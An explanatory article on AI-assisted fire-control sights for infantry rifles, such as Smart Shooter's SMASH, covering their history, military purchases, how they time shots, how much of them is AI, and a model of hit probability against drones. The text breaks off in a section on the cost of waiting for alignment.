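# AI fire control for infantry weapons: accuracy, human control and the line to autonomous weapons

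## What is fire control, and why are armies putting it on rifles?

Fire control is the sensing, calculation and aiming that make a shot at a chosen target likely to hit. On a tank or warship, it includes a rangefinder, instruments that measure wind and the vehicle's motion, a computer that calculates where the gun must point, and motors that point it. In the past decade, manufacturers have made parts of this equipment small enough to fit on an infantry rifle or a small motorised mount, and armies now buy these smaller systems mainly to shoot down small drones. The product with the longest public record is SMASH, a family of rifle sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. A SMASH sight tracks a target in its camera image and delays the shot until the rifle is aimed to hit it.

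Navies needed fire control first, because their guns reached further than a gunner could judge by eye. An early twentieth-century battleship fired at ships more than ten kilometres away. Its shells took many seconds to arrive, and both ships moved in the meantime, so navies built mechanical computers to predict where the target would be. Some warships also carried gyroscopes that closed the firing circuit when the ship rolled through the right angle. By the 1970s tanks had laser rangefinders and electronic ballistic computers, and many modern tanks will not fire until the gun is aligned with the gunner's stabilised sight. Rifle systems that choose the moment of firing therefore apply an old idea to a much smaller weapon.

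Riflemen had less to gain from fire control. Hitting a person standing still 200 metres away takes little calculation because the bullet arrives in about a quarter of a second, but a drone crossing at 20 metres per second moves 5 metres in that time. A rifle also has no engine to power the equipment and no hull to carry its weight. In Globes' *Bringing air force precision fire to light weapons*, an interview from March 2026, Smart Shooter's chief executive Michal Mor names weight, price and robustness as the obstacles. She and her co-founder Avshalom Erlich came from the missile division of the Israeli arms maker Rafael, where weapons arrive wrapped and stay in good storage. When a soldier gets a weapon, she says, "the first thing they do is bang it up." The weight has come down since the company was founded in 2011. A company manager told Wasserbly (2022), a reporter for the defence publisher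 Janes, that a lighter battery and smaller circuit boards had cut the SMASH 2000L to about 1.5 pounds (0.7 kg), about 40% lighter than the previous model.

Mor told Globes that she originally wanted to help infantry who were going into ground operations with plain iron sights. The Israeli military later asked the company for a way to hit incendiary balloons floating over from Gaza, so the engineers had to rework the software for targets against open sky. That work carried over to drones. The sights can still track targets on the ground, including people.

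### Six steps and four kinds of equipment

An engagement, from the first sign of a target to the shot, breaks down into six steps:

1. Detect: notice that something is there.
2. Identify: work out what it is and whose it is.
3. Select: decide to engage this object and no other.
4. Aim: point the weapon where bullet and target will meet, which for a moving target means some distance ahead of it (the lead).
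5. Time the shot: pick the instant when the weapon points there.
6. Fire: release the round.

With an ordinary rifle, the soldier does all six, the last two with a single squeeze of the trigger. The new equipment separates those two.

An aiming aid measures range and conditions and shows the soldier where to aim, but it does not control the trigger. The US Army's M157, the sight for its newest infantry rifle, is an aiming aid.

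A shot-timing sight also takes over the fifth step. The soldier locks a target by telling the system which object in view to follow, then holds the trigger while the sight waits for alignment. Wasserbly writes that on SMASH, the software draws a box around an object in the sight, and the soldier locks it with a switch on the front of the rifle. The box also helps somewhat with detection, but it shows only that the software has found something it can track. The soldier still has to tell whether the object is hostile.

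With a handheld weapon that corrects its own aim, the soldier points it roughly at the target, and small motors correct the small remaining error by moving the barrel relative to the part the soldier holds. None of the purchases described below is for this kind of weapon.

A gun station is a motorised mount that points a gun by itself or by remote control. Smart Shooter makes one called the SMASH Hopper. Mor says the company's remote systems weigh under 20 kg, light enough for a jeep, a small ground robot or a robotic dog, while others on the market weigh hundreds of kilograms. The operator works from a tablet, and the mount does all of the aiming. A mount with a camera, motors and an electric trigger already has the hardware for every other step too, so which steps the operator still performs depends largely on the software.

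Some products fit these categories badly. JNS's *Israel Weapon Industries delivers anti-drone rifle system to Thailand* describes the Arbel, a rival to SMASH that reached the Thai military in October 2026. The Arbel times shots but is not a sight. It replaces the lower part of the rifle and works with any sight. The first round fires as it would from a normal rifle, and the computer times the rounds that follow while the soldier keeps the trigger back.

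People who debate such weapons often sort them by the human's place in a "loop" of decision and action. A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot engage a target without that person's approval. A person is on the loop when the weapon can engage by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the weapon engages and nobody can step in.

This vocabulary is convenient but rather coarse. A soldier with an aiming aid and a soldier with a shot-timing sight are both in the loop, because neither weapon fires unless someone pulls the trigger, but with the shot-timing sight a computer determines when the shot is fired. Smart Shooter says that SMASH works automatically, not autonomously, in a company statement that Lappin (2022) reported for Janes. United States policy instead bases the distinction on target selection.

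### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot flies using its onboard camera, often with explosives aboard. If the pilot steers by radio, the obvious cheap defence is jamming, which drowns out the signal. Jamming doesn't work on drones that use optical fibre, because pictures and commands travel along a thin cable that unspools from the drone as it flies.

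Stracquadanio (2026), in *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*, describes the spread of fiber-optic drones from Ukraine to Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed group in Lebanon. The drones appeared there shortly after Hezbollah attacked Israel on 2 March 2026, and by the end of that month the group had released video of one attacking an Israeli tank. They appear to be made locally from 3D-printed parts and civilian electronics. Ali Jazini, a military expert close to Hezbollah, put the cost at $300 to $400 each. He has an obvious interest in making the weapon sound cheap, but the argument for a cheap defence would still hold if the true price were several times higher.

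A shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile such as the American Stinger costs several hundred thousand dollars, so an army that answers each drone with a missile spends roughly a thousand times as much as its enemy. That ratio overstates the problem, because the defender should compare the missile's price with the value of what the drone would have destroyed, and a missile that saves a tank is worth its price. But no army can sustain that spending against an enemy who sends drones every day. A rifle cartridge costs around a dollar, and infantry already carry rifles. A sight that tracks its target by camera also works the same way whether the drone is controlled by radio or by fibre-optic cable.

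The drawback is the sights' short range, which Smart Shooter gives as 250 metres by day and 100 metres by night for the version the Dutch military ordered. A drone flying straight in at 20 metres per second covers 250 metres in 12.5 seconds and 100 metres in five. The US Army therefore treats the sights as its innermost layer of defence. An Army spokesperson confirmed that larger equipment engages drones further out and soldiers shoot at the ones that get through (Schogol, 2026, *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones*). According to Shephard's *US Pentagon pushes procurement of dismounted counter-UAS capabilities*, the American services are looking for lighter equipment for soldiers on foot, with automated targeting, less work for the operator and a lower cost per engagement.

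### Who has bought the sights

In June 2020 the US Department of Defense approved an assessment of the counter-drone equipment its forces had bought in a hurry. The US Army's *Army announces selection of interim C-sUAS systems* (2020) lists Bal Chatri, Drone Buster and Smart Shooter as the three handheld systems selected. (C-sUAS stands for counter-small unmanned aircraft system.) The department's new joint counter-drone office was to guide later investment. Smart Shooter has since advertised SMASH as the only "kinetic" option for soldiers on foot, meaning the only one that physically strikes the drone.

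The Dutch military ordered SMASH in February 2022 after about a year of testing. Lappin's report of the company's announcement doesn't give the order's value or the number of units.

Britain has been more open. The British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*, from June 2023, reports an order of 225 sights for £4.6 million, with delivery to very-high-readiness units by the end of that year. Janes adds that the order fell under a five-year framework worth £20 million. Fiorenza's *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, from 2024 or later, reports 500 sights on order, with one going to each platoon of 16 Air Assault Brigade as they arrived. It is unclear whether the 500 include the original 225. A platoon has roughly thirty soldiers, so even in a well-equipped brigade nearly everyone still has an ordinary sight.

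Germany's first order, which Army Technology dates to 2023, was for Smart Shooter systems for the G27P assault rifle. The procurement office did not publish a quantity, according to UAS Vision's *German Army Procures SMARTSHOOTER's Infantry Anti-Drone Systems*. The headline of C-UAS Hub's *German Ministry of Defense to Procure 500 SMARTSHOOTER Systems* puts a later follow-on order at 500, but a headline is thin support for that figure. The newest European customer is a NATO member that the company has not named. CPM Defence Network's *Smart Shooter erhält Auftrag im Wert von 1,1 Mio. US-Dollar* (2026) reported that order on 30 November 2026. UA.News' *Israeli defense company Smart Shooter receives $1.1 million NATO contract* gives delivery in the second quarter of 2027, with options open until the end of 2028.

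The US Army awarded a contract for the SMASH 2000L in October 2022, and larger US orders followed from 2025. Most of the published figures come from Smart Shooter, including those in EDR Magazine's *Smartshooter awarded a $13M U.S. Army contract* (2025), EDR Magazine's *Smart Shooter expands U.S. Defense activity with first JIATF-401 order* (2026) and sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026). Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter's *Smart Shooter wins US$10.7 million US Army deal* also mentions a July 2025 Marine Corps contract but doesn't give its value. JIATF-401, the buyer in two rows of the table, is Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which the Pentagon set up in August 2025 to coordinate defence against small drones. The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* covers the task force's latest and by far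 largest agreement with the company.

| Announced | Buyer | Sum | Number of sights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Army | $13 million | undisclosed | EDR Magazine |
| March 2026 | JIATF-401 | $2.4 million, plus options of $2.3 million | 210 (possibly including options) | EDR Magazine |
| May 2026 | Army | $10.7 million | undisclosed | Schogol |
| June 2026 | Navy | $1.8 million | not stated | sUAS News |
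| June 2026 | Marine Corps | $3.4 million, plus options of $2.4 million | not stated | sUAS News |
| September 2026 | JIATF-401 | up to $150 million over 36 months | set order by order | The Jerusalem Post |

Unlike the other rows, the $150 million in the last row is a ceiling on what the government may order over three years, with Smart Shooter as sole supplier. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* reports that the government has made no binding commitment to spend it, and that the company will not include it in its order backlog. The firm orders in the table total $31.3 million, about a fifth of the ceiling. Smart Shooter's shares still rose 30.63% in a day on the news.

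Gun stations are a much smaller business so far. CTech's *Smart Shooter Backlog Hits $51.6 Million After Surge in New Orders* reports two Israeli contracts for the Hopper in May and June 2026. Together they were worth about $4.2 million, out of roughly $43 million in new orders for the half-year. The United States accounted for 55% of those new orders.

### What one sight costs

Buyers rarely publish both the total price and the quantity of an order. Mor declined to tell Zona Militar how many sights the Army's $13 million would buy. The March 2026 order is the best American example with both figures, though it is easy to misread. Schogol's article describes it as just over 200 scopes for $6.1 million, or about $29,000 each.

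Dividing $6.1 million by 210 overstates the price of each sight. The US Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* gives the $6.1 million as the combined value of 210 sights and one AeroVironment Titan Cerberus XL, a separate counter-drone system. Defense Daily's *JIATF-401 Awards Small Counter-Drone Contracts To SmartShooter, AeroVironment* also treats the purchase as two awards. Smart Shooter's base contract was $2.4 million, or about $11,400 per sight, including spare parts and training.

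This figure may be too low. Neither the company nor the department has made clear whether the 210 include sights the task force could buy under the $2.3 million of options. If they do, the price per sight doubles to about $22,400, including spares and training. The British order is some reason to favour the higher figure, since £4.6 million for 225 sights is about £20,400 each, or $26,000 at the exchange rate Janes used, though that contract may also have covered more than hardware. The American price is probably between $11,000 and $22,000 per sight, including support. That is many times the price of the rifle, which may be one reason why a British platoon gets one sight.

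At those prices, the full $150 million would buy about 6,700 to 13,100 sights, or fewer after paying for software updates and long-term maintenance. Smart Shooter says the US already has thousands. The same task force has set a higher spending ceiling for another defense against these drones. The US Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract* describes a three-year agreement with Perennial Autonomy, mainly for low-cost drones that intercept other drones.

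## How does a computerised sight control the moment of firing?

A shot-timing sight delays the shot until the barrel points where a computer predicts the bullet and target will meet. Until then, a device in the rifle's grip stops the trigger from completing its travel.

The delay helps because nobody can hold a rifle perfectly still. From 100 metres, a drone 30 centimetres across looks about a third as wide as the full moon, and a standing soldier's aim drifts back and forth across a target that small. When the sight lines up, a computer can react much faster than a person, who needs roughly a fifth of a second and may have drifted off the target by then.

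### TrackingPoint's civilian rifle

The Texas company TrackingPoint sold American civilians a rifle with this kind of sight about five years before the Israeli military put SMASH into service in 2018. Popular Science's *‘Intelligent’ Rifle Lets You Pre-Tag Your Target, Then Fire When Ready* (2012) describes a scope that let a shaky shooter "tag" a target, then kept the rifle from firing until it lined up with the tag. The first rifles shipped in May 2013 for around $25,000 each, and the company planned to make 400 to 500 that year, according to Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*.

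The shooter watched a screen instead of looking through glass. Recoil explains that the sight contained a camera, a laser rangefinder and a computer, which worked out the bullet's path from inputs such as range, temperature and the upward or downward angle of the shot. The shooter had to enter the wind. When a reviewer for The Truth About Guns set the wind and tagged a target, the crosshairs dropped, because the barrel has to point higher to make up for the bullet's fall over a long distance. The reviewer then held the trigger down and raised the crosshairs back to the tag. Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2014), apparently describing the same rifle, adds that the aiming mark turned from blue to red once the shooter pulled the trigger, and that the trigger would not go all the way back until the mark was exactly on the tag.

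If the shooter set the wind wrongly, a TrackingPoint rifle would fire at the calculated moment and still miss. SMASH has the same weakness, since its computer delays the shot until the barrel reaches the calculated aim point, even if the calculation is wrong. The TrackingPoint rifle's software was also vulnerable. Fortune (2015) reported that two security researchers had shown that an outsider could tamper with the rifle's calculations.

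Smart Shooter seems to have reached the idea separately. *US 10,097,764 B2* (Ehrlich, 2018), a patent from the company's co-founder, whose name also appears as Erlich, claims a priority date of March 2011, well before TrackingPoint's rifle appeared. The companies also had different problems to solve. TrackingPoint advertised hits at 1,000 yards (914 metres), where the hard part is working out how far the bullet will fall and drift. Smart Shooter's SMASH works within 300 metres, where the bullet's path is simpler but the target may be tiny and fast, so its software has to help find and track the target.

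### One engagement with SMASH

Suppose a soldier carrying a SMASH 2000L hears a drone. Until then, the sight has worked as an ordinary red-dot sight, which shows a glowing dot where the bullet should go. The soldier double-clicks a button on top of the sight to switch it to drone mode, which is for much smaller targets than ground mode, according to Scott Thompson, who runs Smart Shooter's US subsidiary, in *Marines to field new smart scope to help shoot down small drones* (Schogol, 2025). The soldier looks through clear glass with markers projected onto it by day and watches a low-light video display at night.

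The computer then searches the camera's images for something to put its box around. On the SMASH X4, the magnifying version that British forces use, movement triggers the box. Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones* gives a quadcopter's turning rotors and a fixed-wing drone's oscillation as examples.

Movement is a good cue for finding drones against an empty sky, but a sight that searches for it can also put boxes around birds and swaying branches. It may miss a drone flying low in front of trees, because the drone stands out less from the background. Dim light makes drones harder to pick out, which probably explains much of the gap between the sights' day and night ranges.

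New kinds of drone also cause problems for the sight. Shir Ahuvia, Smart Shooter's vice-president of product, told The Jerusalem Post in May 2026 that drones often fly slowly while gathering intelligence and then accelerate sharply to attack, and that an FPV drone flies differently once it carries a munition. When the company sees a new threat, it records images and its engineers work out how to adapt the software. Until soldiers receive the update, their sights remain adjusted for older drones.

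Smart Shooter's *SMASH AD* (2022), the datasheet for a heavier counter-drone model, describes a sight that can display target information from an external sensor. The information shows the soldier where to look, but the soldier still has to find the drone in the sight before locking onto it.

Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), the datasheet for a sight that the company treats as essentially the same product as the 2000L, divides the sequence into four stages: aim, suggest, lock and fire. The soldier appears to use one button for the middle two, pressing it to get a suggested target and releasing it to lock that target. If two objects are in view, the sight may suggest the wrong one, and a soldier with a few seconds to act may lock it anyway.

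Smart Shooter's published ranges for its sights have fallen. The 2022 datasheet for the SMASH AD gives 250 metres against small drones by day, Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2024) gives 200 metres, and its 2026 edition gives 100 metres, though that edition also advertises "superior performance in lock, track, and hit ranges". Smart Shooter doesn't explain the change. The older numbers may have been optimistic, or the newer one may assume smaller and faster drones.

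After the lock, the tracker looks for the same object in each new camera image. The British Army says the sight keeps its lock even if the target or the soldier moves. A tracker can still lose a drone that passes behind a tree or in front of the sun, and then the computer has no aim point and cannot time a shot. If a second drone crosses in front of the first, their shapes overlap in the image and the tracker may then follow the wrong one. This could be worse than losing the track, because the soldier is already holding the trigger and the weapon can fire at something the soldier never chose.

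The 2022 and 2024 datasheets both claim that SMASH tracks a target "even through a crowd", where switching the track to another person would matter most. The 2026 datasheet omits that phrase, again without explanation.

While the tracker runs, the computer keeps recalculating the aim point. *SMASH2000* (Gramegna, 2026), an enthusiastic article by an Army veteran, lists the inputs as range, speed, direction, the upward angle of the shot and the type of ammunition. According to the datasheets, the soldier chooses between stored ammunition settings, so choosing the wrong one shifts the aim point. A knock to the sight can also shift the aim, because the calculation is only useful if the sight keeps its zero, the alignment between where it points and where the bullets land.

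### The held trigger

*Drone busting* (Lange, 2025) reports how instructors at the US military's counter-drone school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, describe the last step. The soldier locks the target and starts squeezing the trigger. Crosshairs appear in the sight, and the soldier moves the rifle to bring them onto the target. Once the computer calculates a good probability of a hit, it sends a command to the pistol grip that allows the soldier to complete the trigger pull.

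On this account, the soldier's finger still fires the rifle, and the sight only removes a block on firing. The older datasheets aptly call the part in the grip a "Fire Block Mechanism", while the 2026 datasheet lists a "Fire Timing Mechanism" instead. American Security Today notes that alignment alone is not enough, so a soldier who releases the trigger before the rifle fires cancels the shot.

Many descriptions of SMASH are less precise than this. A US Army photo caption by Magana (2025) says that the attachment lets the weapon "fire automatically at its targets", which omits the soldier's pull of the trigger. Gramegna writes that the system releases the firing pin, but the datasheets and the instructors' account fit better with a device in the grip that frees the trigger. heise online's *Smash 2000L* says that the soldier can fire only if a hit is guaranteed. No sight can guarantee a hit,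 because the drone may turn after the bullet has left the barrel.

Israel National News' *The IDF's new anti-drone weapon* says that the sight signals the soldier when to fire, and doesn't mention a blocked trigger. This may be loose wording too, or it could describe a different setting. According to The War Zone's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones*, customers can configure the block, and the British Army says its rifles have it. Without the block, the sight would only help the soldier aim and give a well-timed prompt to fire, so the soldier's reaction time would again affect the shot.

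Smart Shooter doesn't publish how closely the rifle must line up before the grip frees the trigger. The patent mentions an "epsilon logic module" that calculates a target "aim-point/area" for the firing decision. Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a small permitted error, so the name suggests a tolerance around the ideal aim point. The 2026 datasheet refers to a "firing zone" that the computer keeps updating. A smaller zone means fewer misses among the shots fired, but the soldier waits longer for each shot and may never get one.

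Paul Bliefernich, a Fort Sill instructor, says the wait before firing can last from a few seconds to two minutes because the system is "doing calculations". The arithmetic should take a fraction of a second, so most of a long wait is probably spent getting a steady track and bringing the rifle into line. Two minutes may be acceptable at Fort Sill, where students learn to jam a drone so that it hovers while a second person shoots it. But it is far too long against an attacking drone, which can cover the last 100 metres in five seconds.

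The conditions for release also don't cover what else is near the line of fire. *Drone-Elimination Fire Control System*, a product description from Mobility Engineering Technology, claims that SMASH will hit "the target and nothing else", and the older datasheets claim that it will keep friendly forces safe. None of these documents lists a check for a person who steps in front of the rifle or stands behind the target. The soldier has to watch for that and keep watching while the trigger is held back.

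### Free fire and flat batteries

A soldier can switch the fire control off and use the weapon as an ordinary rifle. Mobility Engineering Technology describes a free-fire mode in which the soldier aims through the red-dot sight and fires manually. Another click turns the fire control back on. Free-fire mode is the obvious choice if an enemy appears a few metres away, or if the tracker keeps losing a drone that the soldier can plainly see.

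Switching takes only a click, but the soldier has to realise it is needed. If the rifle doesn't fire when the soldier squeezes the trigger, the sight may still be waiting for alignment, a cartridge may be jammed or the magazine may be empty. Each needs a different response, and with a drone a few seconds away the soldier has little time to work out which it is. Soldiers would need to practise this until it is automatic.

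The computer can't help the shooter once the battery is flat. According to the 2026 datasheet, the battery lasts 72 hours or up to 3,600 assisted shots, so this is mainly a problem for soldiers who spend days away from a charger. The SMASH X4 has an aiming mark etched into the glass, which Smart Shooter says allows shooting without battery power. This implies that the X4's trigger doesn't stay blocked when the power fails. The SMASH 3000 datasheets list no etched mark and don't cover what the grip does without power.

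### The M157 leaves the trigger alone

The M157, the sight for the US Army's new M7 rifle and M250 automatic rifle, helps the soldier with where to aim rather than when to fire. It was known until recently as the XM157. DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, lists its parts as a magnifying scope, a laser rangefinder, sensors for the surrounding conditions, a ballistic solver and a display that overlays information on the view. The solver calculates the bullet's path from the range and conditions. Janes, summarising the Army's requirements for manufacturers, describes the result as an adjusted aim point within the soldier's field of view.

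The soldier puts that aim point on the target and chooses when to fire. The Truth About Guns notes that the electronics only project information onto a transparent display inside an otherwise normal scope. If they fail, the soldier can still aim with an etched mark and fire the rifle.

The M157 helps most with distant targets, because the soldier no longer has to guess the distance or remember how far the bullet drops. The soldier still has to hold the rifle steady and choose when to fire. None of these descriptions mentions software that follows a moving target, so against a crossing drone the soldier would also have to judge how far ahead of it to aim. The sight suits the job the Army bought it for, since DOT&E gives the mission of the new weapons as fighting enemy soldiers on foot.

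The two designs also fail differently. When an M157 calculates the wrong aim point, the soldier can notice that it looks wrong and ignore it. SMASH displays its aim point too, but a soldier who distrusts it has to switch to free fire before shooting somewhere else. Both designs depend on the zero, and DOT&E reports that most M250s with the M157 lost theirs in testing. If a shot-timing sight lost its zero, it would block shots that might have hit and release shots that would miss.

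### Where each system gets its range

The aim point depends on range because, during a longer flight, the bullet falls further and a moving target travels further. The M157 and TrackingPoint's rifle both measure range with a built-in laser, which times a pulse of light to the target and back, while SMASH does so less consistently.

Smart Shooter's product page *SMASH AD* says that this version has a built-in laser rangefinder, which the soldier uses to validate the target's range. The company's 2022 datasheet for the same model does not list one, so the rangefinder may have been added later. It is optional on the SMASH X4, and Fiorenza reports that the British version has one. Neither datasheet for the SMASH 3000 lists a rangefinder or any other way of obtaining range.

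| System | How it gets range | Does it control the trigger? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH 2000L/3000 | No rangefinder listed, method not stated | Yes | Smart Shooter |
| SMASH AD | Built-in laser | Yes | Smart Shooter |
| SMASH X4 | Optional laser | Yes, if the buyer chooses | Smart Shooter, The War Zone |
| M157 | Built-in laser | No | DOT&E |
| TrackingPoint | Built-in laser | Yes | Recoil, Popular Science |

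The gap in the first row matters because American forces have bought the 2000L and now its successor, the 2000LE. Gramegna writes that the computer calculates range after the lock, but doesn't say how. It most likely estimates range from the drone's size in the camera image. That requires assuming the drone's real size, because a drone 25 centimetres across at 100 metres looks as big as one 50 centimetres across at 200 metres. If the computer treated the first as the second, it would aim more than twice as far ahead of a crossing drone as it should.

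Estimating range from a single camera is an open research problem. *DroneDAR* (Peterson, Mayers and Han, 2026) says it remains difficult for small, distant drones because their apparent size varies so much, backgrounds are cluttered and the visual cues are noisy. The paper did not test SMASH and deals with long-range imagery, so the difficulty may be smaller within 100 metres. A short maximum range would also limit the effect of a poor estimate, which may be one reason the 2026 datasheet gives a lower figure.

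If the laser beam misses the drone, the rangefinder may measure the distance to the trees behind it instead. The SMASH AD's procedure gives the soldier a chance to notice a reading that is obviously wrong.

### How much of this is AI?

Smart Shooter and its customers now regularly describe SMASH as AI. Thompson told Schogol in 2026 that it works by "computer vision, AI, and advanced algorithms". In a US Army caption, Robinson (2026) credits "computer vision and machine learning". Forces News' *Airborne soldiers do some smart shooting with new sight* says the sight uses artificial intelligence.

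Computer vision is software that extracts information from images, for example to find and follow a drone. It doesn't have to involve machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. A programmer can instead write a rule that flags anything moving against the sky. Ehrlich's patent, which describes detecting a potential target from its features, has a priority date of 2011, before neural networks became the standard tool for recognising objects in images.

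Smart Shooter's 2024 datasheet for the SMASH 3000 refers to "sophisticated image-processing software" and proprietary algorithms, and doesn't mention machine learning. The 2026 edition says that "advanced image processing and machine learning" power the sight. The company may have added a trained detector between editions, or it may have changed its marketing. Ahuvia describes recording images of new drones and taking them to the engineers, which fits a detector that learns from examples, though engineers could also use the images to rewrite rules by hand.

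The computer calculates ballistics from known relations between range, gravity, air resistance and time of flight, much as mechanical computers did on battleships. This is not AI in any useful sense. Singapore's Ministry of Defence says that the makers of the rifle it describes adjusted their mathematical model using thousands of live test shots. That is learning from data in a broad sense, but by that standard a printed artillery table would also count as AI.

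The release of the shot is simpler still. In the public descriptions, the computer compares where the rifle points with where it ought to point. Gyroscopes on old warships did something similar without software. Smart Shooter (2025) says that the computer "makes the split-second decision" about when to fire, which suggests more judgement than those descriptions show. "AI" is a fair label for the device as a whole and probably for its tracker, but heise online's phrase "AI-controlled fire control unit" overstates the AI's role.

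An engineer can check the sight's ballistic calculation by entering the range and ammunition and comparing the result with where real bullets land. A trained detector is harder to check, because it can recognise every drone in a test and then miss one with an unfamiliar shape or an unusual background. Each software update can also change the detector, so a sight that an army tested one year may miss different drones the next, even if its hardware is the same.

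## How much can a computer raise the chance of hitting a drone?

A computer can greatly raise the chance of a hit, because the shooter causes most of the error in a rifle shot. In a simple model of a shot at a small drone 100 metres away, cutting the aiming error to a third raises the chance of a hit from about 12% to about 68%. The chance of stopping the drone rises by less, because the shooter still has to lock onto the drone and fire in time, and the bullet has to do enough damage.

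### How far ahead to aim

A bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes 150 ÷ 800 = 0.1875 seconds to reach a drone 150 metres away. If the drone is crossing the soldier's view at 20 metres per second, it moves 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75 metres in that time, so the soldier has to aim that far ahead of it. For a drone 30 centimetres across, that is more than twelve times its width.

A soldier without a computer has to guess this distance against an empty sky. A sight with a camera can measure how quickly the drone's direction changes and multiply that by the bullet's flight time to get the lead as an angle. But the flight time depends on the range. If the computer uses a range of 165 metres when the drone is at 150, the range and the lead are both 10% too large. The bullet then passes 37.5 centimetres ahead of the drone's centre and misses, because the drone's radius is only 15 centimetres. To hit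 this drone, the range must be accurate to within 4%, or 6 metres.

Range matters much less when the drone hovers, because the computer only has to allow for the bullet's fall. The same 10% error then moves the impact by about 2 centimetres. A drone flying straight at the soldier also needs almost no lead. The lead calculation matters most when the soldier is protecting someone else, such as the crew of a vehicle off to one side.

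### From aiming error to hit probability

Even with the right lead, shots scatter around the aim point. Strohm (2013), in *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, explains that analysts commonly assume a bell curve for the scatter in each direction, horizontal and vertical. If both curves are equally wide and centred on a round target, the hit probability is

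P = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²)

Here r is the target's radius and s is the standard deviation of the error on each axis, both measured at the target. When r equals s, 39% of shots hit, and when r is three times s, 99% hit.

Aiming errors are angles, so the same error does more harm further away. One milliradian is 10 centimetres at 100 metres and 20 centimetres at 200 metres. The first two rows of the table use round numbers to illustrate this. The other three use errors that the US Army estimated for real rifles and shooters. Weaver (1990), in *System Error Budgets, Target Distributions and Hitting Performance Estimates for General-Purpose Rifles*, compiled them from decades of tests. (An error budget is a list of everything that can move a shot off target, with a size for each item.)

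| Source of the aiming error | Error at 100 m (milliradians) | Hit probability at 100 m | Error at 200 m (milliradians) | Hit probability at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: unsteady aim | 3 | 12% | 3 | 3% |
| Illustration: steadier aim | 1 | 68% | 1 | 25% |
| Weaver: worst third of results in field experiments | 5.3 | 4% | 3.6 | 2% |
| Weaver: recruits on the qualification range | 1.5 | 39% | 1.2 | 18% |
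| Weaver: M16A2 rifle fired from a rest | 0.25 | over 99% | 0.26 | 99% |

All of these hit probabilities were calculated by putting an error into the formula with a radius of 15 centimetres, and Weaver's shooters fired at man-sized targets on the ground. Still, the last row shows how much room there is for improvement, because the rifle and its ammunition are accurate enough to hit a small drone nearly every time at 200 metres. The shooter causes nearly all of the misses.

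A soldier under attack may do even worse than the third row shows. Weaver warns that no peacetime experiment can reproduce the fear of combat, and advises readers to treat any figure labelled a "combat" aiming error with extreme caution. The aiming errors he reports also grow at short range, reaching nearly 12 milliradians at 25 metres in the worst field results. A likely reason is that soldiers hurry shots at close targets and often point the rifle without properly aiming it, as Shisler and Mango (1992) report in *Advanced Combat Rifle (ACR) Program, Volume I, ACR Program Summary*.

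The model also overstates the chance of a hit because it treats a drone as a solid disc. A quadcopter has gaps between its arms and is mostly thin when seen from the side. If its outline is 30 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres high, the 68% in the second row falls to about 27%.

### What shot timing can and can't correct

Strohm divides errors into biases, which push every shot in an engagement the same way, and random errors, which change from one shot to the next. A shooter can correct a bias by aiming off in the opposite direction, but cannot correct a random error because nobody can predict which way it will push the next shot.

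A shot-timing sight doesn't have to predict the soldier's tremor, because it delays the shot until the barrel lines up. Some error remains because the rifle keeps moving during the few milliseconds before the bullet leaves the barrel, and there are several other errors the sight can't correct. The error sizes below are for the drone crossing at 150 metres.

| Source of error | Effect at 150 metres | Does a shot-timing sight reduce it? |
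|---|---|---|
| Hand tremor | 15 cm for each milliradian | Yes |
| Late trigger pull | Up to 4 m for a delay of 0.2 seconds, if the rifle isn't following the drone | Yes |
| Misjudged lead | 38 cm if the lead is 10% wrong | Yes, if range and speed are right |
| Wrong range | 38 cm if the range is 10% wrong | No |
| Turn after the bullet has left | 17 cm if the drone accelerates sideways at 1 g | No |
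| Spread of rifle and ammunition | About 4 cm (one standard deviation) | No |
| Crosswind | Several centimetres in a moderate wind | No |
| Lost zero | 15 cm for each milliradian | No |

A better rangefinder would shrink the fourth error, but no equipment on the rifle can reduce the fifth, because the drone has almost a fifth of a second to turn while the bullet is in the air. A nimble drone can easily accelerate at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object. The distance this moves the drone grows with the square of the bullet's flight time, and at 200 metres it is about 31 centimetres. This is one good reason to hold fire until a drone is closer.

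Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total depends mostly on the largest one. If a soldier's aim has an error of 3 milliradians and the rifle and ammunition add 0.25, the total is 3.01 milliradians. Better ammunition would therefore barely improve that soldier's accuracy.

Biases, such as mistakes about range and wind, matter more when the shooter's aim is steadier. Weaver writes that an ordinary rifleman's aiming error is large enough to hide small mistakes of this kind, but a sniper's aim is so steady that they decide whether the shot hits. A sniper who misjudges range or wind will, in Weaver's words, "with great precision, miss the target". Shot timing reduces an ordinary soldier's aiming error, so the same mistakes can make him miss too.

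In the hit model, a shot with an aiming error of 1 milliradian and the right range hits the drone 150 metres away 39% of the time. If the range is 10% wrong and the drone is crossing, this falls to about 3%. With an aiming error of 3 milliradians, the same range error only lowers the chance from about 5% to 4%. When the range is wrong, the unsteady shooter is therefore slightly more likely to hit, because some of the badly aimed shots hit the drone by luck.

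The public specifications of the SMASH 2000L don't list a rangefinder, which could matter a great deal. If the sight estimates range poorly, it will hit hovering drones much more often than crossing ones. A test that used only hovering drones wouldn't reveal the problem.

### The cost of waiting

The closer the alignment a sight demands, the longer the soldier waits for a shot. An invented example shows how steep that trade-off is.

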